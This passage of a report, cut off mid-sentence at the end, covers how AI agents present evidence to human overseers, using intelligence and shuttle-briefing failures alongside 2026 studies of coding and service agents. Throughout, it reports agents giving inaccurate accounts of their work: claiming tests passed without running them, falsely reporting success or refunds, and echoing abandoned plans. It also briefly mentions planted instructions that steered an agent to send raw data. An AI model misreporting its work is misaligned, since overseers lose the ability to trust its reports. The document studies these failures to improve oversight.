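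Some conclusions were built on earlier ones, which the Senate committee calls "layering". The estimate's conclusion that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had as much as 500 tons of them depended largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving such weapons in spring 2002. That judgment depended largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of being right, given that the one before it is, the chance that all three are right is only 34%, and a reader who sees only the last step can't see how uncertain it is.

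The judgment about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. US agencies had no direct access to him. Serious doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. Claims from a second informant, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency already knew to be a fabricator, also got into the estimate and the speech, because the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a bad report.

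The commission noticed a related problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Frequent reports on the same topic looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from one source. An agent could make this mistake without anyone lying. It might find three documents that call a database table obsolete, two of which were copied from the third. It should therefore report how many independent sources a claim has, as well as how many documents repeat it.

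The State Department's analysts objected that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons in an integrated way. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) note that this objection appeared in a two-paragraph box after 42 paragraphs supporting the main view. The box was hard to miss, but its size and position made the objection seem minor.

The estimate also said that "most agencies" thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme. Two of the four agencies in that majority mainly collected intelligence and did not analyse all the available sources. The four agencies that did analyse them all were split evenly, and the Department of Energy, which had the nuclear experts, doubted the claim. An agent that reports "three of four checks passed" could mislead an overseer in the same way if the failed check was the only relevant one.

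### How the caveats disappeared

Three days after the secret estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper with almost the same main judgments. The Senate committee compared the two:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" all key parts of the programme are active | All key parts of the programme are active |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons, although "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
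| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for delivering biological agents, but the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for delivering biological agents |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies say they are for a nuclear programme, but the Department of Energy disagrees | Most specialists say so, but "some" disagree |

The public paper added that Iraq could use biological weapons against the US homeland. The secret estimate discussed such attacks elsewhere, but described them as likely mainly if Iraq's government feared for its survival.

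The official in charge of the public paper said he had told the drafters to avoid "we", including in "we judge", because he did not know which agency's name would appear on the paper. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that these were judgments. Officials said they left out the names of the dissenting agencies so that Iraq would not learn which cover stories Americans found believable. Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

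Restoring the missing words would not have fixed the paper, because the secret estimate already overstated the evidence. "We judge" also gives a reader neither a probability nor a reason for doubt. A more serious omission was the admission that the agencies had little specific information about the chemical stockpile. Even a carefully written estimate might still have said the weapons probably existed, so nobody can say whether it would have changed the decision to go to war.

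Agents often shorten one another's work. Suppose one agent reports that no program read a table during the 30 days the logs cover. A second agent summarises this as "the table appears unused", and the permission prompt reads "Delete unused table?" Each step drops only a few words, but the overseer never learns that the logs cover just 30 days.

It helps to state the limit of the evidence within the claim instead of in a separate phrase. "No reads in 30 days" is about as short as "appears unused", and it shows the overseer what the agent checked. If a request has room for only one caveat, the agent should include the one most likely to reverse the decision.

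### What an agent should state

The Senate committee quotes an old rule that analysts should tell policymakers what they know, what they don't know and what they think. For an agent that asks for approval, the cases above suggest four things to state:

- which of its main claims it observed, which it inferred from something else and which it assumed;
- which assumption would overturn the request if it were false;
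- what it did not check;
- what obtainable information would change its estimate, and by how much.

These statements can be wrong too. The Iraq analysts presented what they thought as what they knew, and an agent could sincerely label an assumption as an observation. This is another reason to link each observation to the record behind it.

In the invented deletion case, the agent has read a record showing that the backup passed a test four months ago, which is an observation. "The company has a working backup" is an assumption, because something may have broken since. The claim that Iraq "has" weapons likewise turned old knowledge into a statement about the present.

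The 8% is the chance that someone needs a record and the company can't restore it. Suppose the agent calculated it by multiplying a 20% chance that someone needs a record by a 40% chance that the backup fails. If the 20% stays the same, the chance that the backup fails would have to be below about 31% for the combined risk to fall below the 6.25% threshold.

An agent can look for the linchpin by changing each input in turn and seeing how small a change reverses the decision. Deletion would be worthwhile if the saving were about $26,000 instead of $20,000, but the agent can read the storage bill, so an error that large is unlikely. The 40% is little better than a guess, and a modest change to it reverses the decision. The case for deleting the table therefore depends on whether the backup works.

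The company can also test the backup before it decides. If the test is conclusive, there is a 60% chance that the backup works and the risk of loss falls to about zero, and a 40% chance that it doesn't and the risk rises to 20%. The average is still 8%. The company would delete the table after a pass and keep it after a failure, for an average gain of 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000, less the cost of the test. If the test takes two hours of somebody's time at $100 an hour, it costs $200 and is worth doing.

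A real test would leave some doubt, perhaps because it restores only a sample of the records. Deletion would still pay after a pass as long as the remaining chance of a failed restore was below 31%. The agent could write:

> Deleting customers_old tonight carries about an 8% chance of a $300,000 loss. That risk depends mostly on whether the backup still works. It passed a test four months ago, and I have not tested it since. I have also not asked the finance team whether they use the table. Testing the backup again would take two hours. If it passes, I would put the risk near zero and recommend deletion. If it fails, the risk is about 20% and we should keep the table.

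## Whether the agent's account matches what it did

Suppose the overseer tells the agent to test the backup before deleting the old customer table. The agent later writes in its self-report: "The backup test passed. customers_old is safe to delete." The action log, which the surrounding software writes, shows a restore command that finished without an error and nothing after it. The agent never compared the restored records with the originals, so it has no basis for saying that the backup is complete.

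An agent that needs approval to finish its task stands to gain from being believed, and courts are wary of witnesses in that position. The model that wrote the report also did the work, so if it misread the result of the restore command, the report will repeat the mistake. The log doesn't have that problem, but it is long, and it records what the agent did rather than whether those actions worked.

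### Plans, logs and reports in 5,851 sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 coding sessions. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers agreed to contribute to, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the user. To compare them, the researchers used a language model to extract the planned steps and claims from the agent's text. They then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.

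One study measured omission by matching each claim in a report to an entry in the log. Simple rules, such as looking for the same file name, settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session.

The high omission rate is less alarming than it sounds, because every summary leaves things out. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could be counted as mentioning at most 6.8% of them. A report that listed every file the agent opened would be more complete but much less useful. Omission was also a poor warning sign, because the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

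The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. They scored this list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of actual actions that were listed. The average was 0.202, but a list can score about that low through omissions alone. A reader who lists seven of 59 actions and makes no mistakes scores 2 × 7 ÷ (7 + 59), or 0.21. The researchers also told the model not to pad its list with likely guesses, so much of the low score probably reflects how short the reports were.

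A third measure, which the researchers call repair, tests whether a report resembles the plan more than the work:

repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

Both shares count only steps that appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and then run the tests, but only edits the file. If it reports doing both, both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

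Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose as the agent departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the work.

Part of this correlation follows from how repair is calculated. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, any step the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. Repair can rise above zero only when the agent departs from the plan, but a departure doesn't guarantee that it will, so the drift may still be real. The measure compares only types of action and their order, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that it shows neither an intention to mislead nor an error about outcomes. Still, an overseer who learns that the agent changed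 course partway through has a good reason to look at the log.

### Claims with no action behind them

One agent in the study reported, "All tests pass," but its log contained no test runs, only file reads and commands that searched the text of the test files. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review), but its log contained no command that would create one.

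The study can't show how common such claims are, because its measure of them failed validation. The researchers used a language model to classify whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's results. The model classified 67% of these as supported, while the researchers found support for only 36%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent, so a second model used to check an agent's report may also accept claims that the log doesn't support.

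Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%). Judging by the accuracy figures they give for an automatic detector, roughly one in five individual claims was false or unsupported.

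Developers sometimes notice when an agent misreports its work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, and 22.6% involved inaccurate self-reporting. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even though corrections and objections became less frequent overall. The agents may have improved faster at coding than at describing what they had done.

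### Omissions that matter

A report can be accurate and still leave out something the overseer needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained. A model scored 92.7% when it read the full record and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap at the end was still 34.8 percentage points.

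Many of these questions might not matter to an overseer, so the researchers had two models judge the relevance of a sample. Among the questions both models rated relevant to supervision, the gap was 36.1 points. In one case, an agent had noticed that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their passwords. Its progress reports didn't convey this, although such a fact could lead an overseer to refuse.

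Reports often mentioned an event but gave too little detail for readers to answer questions about it. Adding another brief mention made no detectable difference in these cases. Adding evidence from the record raised readers' scores by about 19 points compared with a bare mention, though the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence. For example, "the restore stopped after 31,000 of 48,000 records" would help an overseer decide what to ask next more than "there was a problem with the backup" would.

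The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers questioned them directly. They had the information but hadn't put it in their reports, so an overseer can often get it by asking what failed along the way and what the agent did not check.

### Confirming actions and confirming outcomes

Software can check many of an agent's claims about its actions against a log, without anyone having to interpret the log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes mechanical checks of whether an agent called a particular tool, what arguments it supplied, and whether a recorded action changed the final state of the system. For example, if the agent claims it restored the backup, software can search the log for the restore command.

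"The backup works" is a claim about an outcome. The log can support it only if the agent ran a suitable check and the log recorded the result. To support "all tests pass", the log would need to show a test run after the last edit, with no failures. Claims about outcomes made up 32% of the claims in the 5,851 sessions, and outcomes are often what an overseer most needs to know.

Even a recorded check may not support the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version. Another agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, 236, but not whether the checker had found errors.

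Overstated success made up 69.3% of the 339 faulty claims that the researchers classified. These were claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong, so the mix may differ among errors that nobody noticed. The researchers recommend that a claim of success name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. For the backup, the agent could write:

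> I restored last night's backup to a test server and compared it with customers_old. All 48,000 records matched. I have not tested whether the company's programs can read the restored copy.

Agents may report success on tasks they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had issued a refund when the database contained none. About one in ten of all airline and retail conversations ended with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The tasks also differed in other ways, so independent checking may not fully explain the gap.

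Advani also asked language models to identify the false successes. Their best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the models and might also mislead a hurried overseer.

These rates would matter a great deal in the deletion case, where the backup has a 40% chance of being broken. Suppose the agent always reports a pass when the backup works, and does so half the time when it is broken, which is roughly how often the airline and retail agents claimed false success. A quarter of its reported passes would then be wrong (0.2 ÷ 0.8). With a 20% chance that someone needs a record, the risk of loss after a reported pass would be 5%, and deletion would gain $4,000 on average. If every reported pass were correct, the risk would be zero and the gain $20,000. If the agent reported a pass for three-quarters of broken backups, deletion would lose about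 $1,300 on average. Older coding agents in another of Advani's tests claimed success in about three-quarters of their failures.

### Tying each claim to a record

Several systems try to connect an agent's claims to the tool results behind them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one in which the software around the model issues a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt records which tool ran, how many results it returned and some of the facts in them. The model can't forge the signature, so if it reports five emails and the receipt shows three, the software can flag the error.

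On 1,800 invented cases, the system caught 94.2% of claims about tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught a smaller share, 82.3%, of inferences the agent had presented as facts, partly because it relied on the model to label its own inferences. It also flagged errors in 4% of the cases that had none. Basu acknowledges that receipts don't reveal incorrect data from a tool or bad reasoning from correct data, and may miss a misleading paraphrase. Real errors may also be subtler than the planted ones.

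Other systems link claims to their evidence while the agent writes. TRACER, which Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested on questions about images, trains a model to attach a record to each sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool result the sentence relies on and shows whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from it. The model answered 78.2% of questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained to use the tools without such records. Making a model identify its evidence may therefore make its work better as well as easier to check, although reinforcement learning also contributed to the gain.

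LEDGER, a system by Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), uses the records of an ordinary session to map each conclusion to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one coding example, the agent's final status mentioned a single passing test run. From the map, a reviewer could see which behaviour each test had covered. But a model infers many of the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original records available.

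A link can also lead to a genuine record that supports a different claim, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts*. An agent might cite a successful backup test of the wrong table, or quote a real revenue figure from the wrong year. To catch the second kind of error, *NumTrace* (2026) records the company, period, unit and exact source of every number in a report.

Signed records and links don't help with an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows that the account sent four. The signatures authenticate the three entries but can't show whether any are missing. The agent may have sent the fourth email, or a person may have used the same account, so an auditor should call the question undecidable rather than guess.

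Zhao and colleagues recommend a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. In an experiment they cite, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Linking each entry to the one before it, a common protection against tampering, exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For the deletion, the second record could be the backup system's log of the restore.

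### What a stated reason is worth

A request usually gives reasons as well as facts. If the agent recommends deleting the table "because it will save $20,000", the overseer can check the saving against the storage bill, but it is much harder to check whether the saving led the agent to propose the deletion. TRACER has the same limit. Yu and colleagues note that a record can show that a tool result supports a sentence without proving that the model used that result.

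Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer, including every factor that made an important difference. One test is to put a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies in 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently left out such hints. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. But a 2026 study found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so some of the reasoning plays no part in reaching it.

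Newer models may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, substantially more faithful than other models. But that study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. *Lie to Me* also cites research suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, which is usually all an overseer reads. A model can also appear faithful while omitting key factors. These experiments mostly concern answers to single questions, so they are weak evidence about what drives an agent's proposal after hours of work.

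Developers can test an agent's stated reasons more directly by changing the factors it called decisive and seeing whether its choice changes as its reasoning implies, a method described in *Position* (2026). For example, a developer could rerun the deletion task on a copy of the company's data with the saving set to zero. If the agent still recommended deletion, the saving was not what decided it. If it changed its recommendation, the saving mattered, but something the agent hadn't mentioned might have mattered too.

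An overseer with one request and a few minutes can't run this test, so they should treat a stated reason as an argument to check rather than as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. If the saving is real and outweighs the risk, deletion may be sensible whatever prompted the proposal. But a factor the agent left out may still have influenced the proposal. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, "the auditor needs this report" could be a true and sensible reason to send the file, even though planted instructions had led the agent to include the raw rows.

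A good reason for one action is also weak grounds for standing permission to take similar ones. An overseer who approves this deletion because of the $20,000 saving might want to let the agent delete other tables whenever the saving is large. If something else drove the proposal, such as the word "old" in the table's name, the agent may next propose deleting a table the company still needs.

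## Arranging the evidence so that the danger can be seen

An agent can give the overseer every relevant fact, each one true and linked to a record, and still fail to warn them. The decisive fact may come last, under a reassuring title, or the danger may appear only when the reader connects two facts from different pages. NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, after engineers had briefed managers about the problem that destroyed each one. Investigators later examined the engineers' charts and slides closely.

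### The charts before the Challenger launch

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint. If the rings sealed too slowly, hot gas could get past them (blow-by) or eat into the rubber (erosion). On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26 to 29°F for the next morning's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. That evening they faxed their charts to NASA and recommended by telephone that the shuttle not fly with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

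They based this mainly on that coldest flight, in January 1985. Gas had got past the first ring at two joints, and the grease there was "black just like coal", as the engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the accident. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past the first ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more had got past on the colder flight, but he had no data to quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

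Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote a count of the 13 charts' contents. Six had no table of O-ring temperatures or damage, and six more covered temperature or damage without relating the two. The charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Both flights had blow-by, so a manager who compared them could easily conclude that temperature didn't matter.

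The Presidential Commission found that managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appeared when the Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm flights was drawn after seeing the results. But all 17 undamaged flights were warm, and a chart of only the damaged flights leaves them out.

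In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley re-analysed the launches before the accident. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. No earlier shuttle had launched within 22 degrees of 31°F, so the 13% is much less certain than the pattern in the table. The University of Waterloo uses their work to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

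### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, gave each flight a damage score and plotted the scores against temperature. The January 1985 flight scored 11 and the October flight scored 4. Tufte argues that if the engineers had shown NASA this plot, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

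Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it, because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at launch and other data that might explain the damage, but received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway. At the January 1985 launch the air was at 64°F, but the rings had warmed to only about 53°F after the shuttle had stood in the cold for days.

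They also think Tufte plotted the wrong kind of damage. His score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson had tested this by squeezing an O-ring between two metal plates, moving the plates slightly apart and timing how long the ring took to fill the gap. The ring kept contact at 100°F but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, the rings in four test motors had held at 47 to 50°F. The engineers therefore argued that nobody should launch so far outside the conditions in which the shuttle had already flown, but did not claim to have proved that cold caused the damage.

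Finally, the paper argues that Tufte's plot mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. That problem wouldn't affect the Presidential Commission's comparison, because the Commission calculated joint temperatures from a thermal model and reported air temperatures separately.

Robison and colleagues make a good case that the engineers don't deserve the blame. They had recommended against the launch and had asked for the missing data months earlier. Their charts could still have been better, as Robison and colleagues accept. For example, the engineers could have listed all 24 flights with the damage to each, and left the temperature blank for the 22 flights where they didn't know it. That table would have shown NASA that the objection about the 75°F flight came from comparing only two of the 24 flights, and that somebody should look up the missing temperatures.

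Even a perfect chart might not have stopped the launch. Thiokol's vice president of engineering testified that the company had ended up trying to prove the motor would fail, and could not. If the true risk of failure was about 13%, an honest chart could not have proved that the motor would fail either.

### Too short and too long

NASA's senior managers had received two earlier briefings about the O-rings. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing for mid-level managers warned that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. At the top-level review that February, a single chart replaced the 18 pages. According to the Presidential Commission, the chart called the problem an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and left out temperature. "Redundancy" meant the second O-ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting as a backup in 1982.

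In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a much fuller briefing, with the whole history of O-ring damage and a page of 14 conclusions and recommendations. The sixth was that if the first ring in one of the main joints leaked, the second might not seal. The eighth was that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical". The thirteenth was that it was safe to keep flying the shuttle as long as the joints passed certain checks. NASA kept flying the shuttle. The Commission later thought the damage history alone was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

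The one-page chart left out the danger, while the August briefing listed it among a dozen other points and ended by recommending that flights continue. The warning was the sixth point on the August page, so cutting the page to its first five points would have removed it, and adding more detail would have made it harder to notice. The page would have been more useful if it had begun with the warning and explained next to it why the engineers still thought flying was safe.

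### The slide about Columbia's foam

As the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented their results to managers in slides. The managers concluded that the foam was no threat to the flight. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died.

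The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report used Tufte's analysis of one of these slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" described the engineers' choice of models, but a busy manager could take the title to mean that the heat-resistant tiles were probably fine. The title did not include an estimate of the damage to Columbia.

Below the title were 11 short statements in bullets and sub-bullets, which gave the slide six levels in all. The last line, at one of the lower levels, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The engineers' model was therefore based on pieces of foam 640 times smaller than the one they thought had hit the wing (later analysis reduced this to about 400 times). Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two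 Models".

The wording also hid the danger. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide. Tufte read the meanings as ranging from an effect just large enough to detect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. The engineers also used "significantly" for the 640-fold difference in size. The reader could not tell from the word how worried to be, and "very unlikely" in a request for approval has the same problem.

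A better slide might not have saved the crew, because the slide was about tiles and the fatal hole was in the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. But managers who read at the top that the tests didn't apply would have known that nobody could say how bad the damage was. They would then have had a strong reason to photograph the wing from the ground or from a satellite, as some engineers had requested.

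An agent could easily make the same mistake. It might title a request "Backup test indicates low risk of data loss", list ten details about the test, and end with "Records restored: 75 of 48,000". The test sampled only one in 640 of the table's records, and the overseer may never reach the last line, which shows this.

### Finding errors in an agent's steps

Many agents show the user a trace, a running list of their steps with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

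In the first study, participants used the Magentic-UI prototype to run three tasks at once, with its ordinary trace on screen. They got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's statement that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two.

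The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium question, the agent might assume that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions.

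People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart may have done worst because it emphasises the process. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from a website.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

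| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display's gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48, and neither came from catching an error. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference arose because participants using the old display rejected two correct answers. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, but with so few participants even this could be chance.

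The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an overseer who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look further. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks raised confidence. These were based on the agent's own trace, so participants saw a check mark even when the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. A neat summary of an inaccurate self-report can therefore mislead people more than the report itself.

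Better displays can help people answer questions about what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a diagram that shows a coding agent's actions as a branching tree, with errors in red. They asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with ordinary logs, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100.

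The tasks probably explain much of the difference between these results. Yan and colleagues asked specific questions, such as where an error had occurred, and their diagram took its information from recorded actions. In the Microsoft studies, participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and the evidence might be that the agent had never looked up a price. An overseer's job is usually closer to the Microsoft task.

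### Four approval screens

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues, with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions, comes closer still, because participants had to approve or refuse an action before it happened. Its four screens each added something to the one before:

- a bare prompt with a short description of the action;
- the same prompt with the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient;
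- those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of events in time order;
- the same facts as the full log, with the relevant events linked and a sentence stating their combined consequence.

In the supplier invoice case, the combined consequence was that the agent would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The log also recorded that the agent had selected raw rows, but the volunteers had to notice that event and connect it to the attachment. Neither screen stated that the action broke the user's rule.

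The table includes d′ (higher is better) and the criterion, c (lower means readier to refuse), which I calculated from the numbers of approvals.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
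| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the bare prompt, and by another 8.3 points when the screen arranged the same facts around their consequence. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimate it at 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise.

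Volunteers also decided faster with the combined consequence than with the full log, and they answered slightly more questions about the request correctly (81.7% compared with 76.7%). They found both screens about equally demanding, and much more demanding than the bare prompt.

Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the bare prompt to 24% with the best screen, but much of that fall came from volunteers being more willing to refuse. If volunteers with the best screen had been as reluctant to refuse as those with the bare prompt, being better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones would have reduced unsafe approvals to only about 45%.

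More suspicion made sense here because half the requests were bad. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the ideal criterion was zero, and the volunteers moved towards it. If only one request in twenty were bad and the mistakes were still equally harmful, the ideal for people with the best screen would be about 1.7, and with a criterion of 0.19 they would refuse far too many requests. But if, at that same rate, approving a bad request did fifteen times as much harm as refusing a good one, the ideal would be about 0.13, and the same volunteers would be close to it. A developer who copies this screen should therefore check how many good requests people refuse.

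The best screen, which showed the combined consequence, did no better than the full log when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either one. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. The researchers suggest a small diagram of the chain or a step-by-step derivation.

### Where the combined consequence comes from

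Everything on the volunteers' screens was accurate, but in practice software has to work out the consequence of an action, and the overseer may never learn about a danger the software misses. The researchers tested a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which data. If the agent copies invoice rows into a report, the monitor keeps a record that the report contains data from those rows, even after the agent renames the file.

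The monitor flagged 107 of 120 planned violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it could track where data came from, but 60% when it couldn't. It also did much worse when the researchers hid part of the record, as might happen with a tool that doesn't report everything it does.

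An overseer who trusts such a statement may stop checking the log, so a wrong statement could do more harm than no statement at all. Hossain and colleagues want a further experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether people notice. The Microsoft results suggest that many people would not notice.

### How to arrange a request

Hossain and colleagues built their best screen on four principles, which also address some of the failures in the shuttle briefings and the Microsoft studies. They tested the principles together, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

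The request should quote the overseer's limits word for word. People forget what they asked for, and an agent that paraphrases "summary totals only" as "the invoice report" leaves out the words that would make the overseer refuse.

It should also show the exact action, taken from the system that will carry it out and not from the agent's description. If any detail, such as the recipient of a file, changes after the overseer has approved the action, the software should ask for approval again.

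The combined effect should come first. In the experiment it appeared just above the buttons, with the user's limits at the top, and the researchers didn't test other positions. The shuttle cases are a better argument for putting it first, since readers who stop early will still have seen it. The title should also state the effect, as in "Delete the only tested copy of 48,000 records" rather than "Database cleanup".

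Each claim still needs a link to its record, which also allows the request to be short without losing the detail.

Finally, the request should show what information is missing. The Challenger engineers were missing 22 temperatures, and the aquarium agent was missing a price and substituted a guess. "I could not find this" should look different from both "this is fine" and "this is wrong". Participants in the second Microsoft study liked the checklist partly because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

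Suppose the overseer in the deletion case had told the agent, "Don't delete anything we can't restore." The request could then read:

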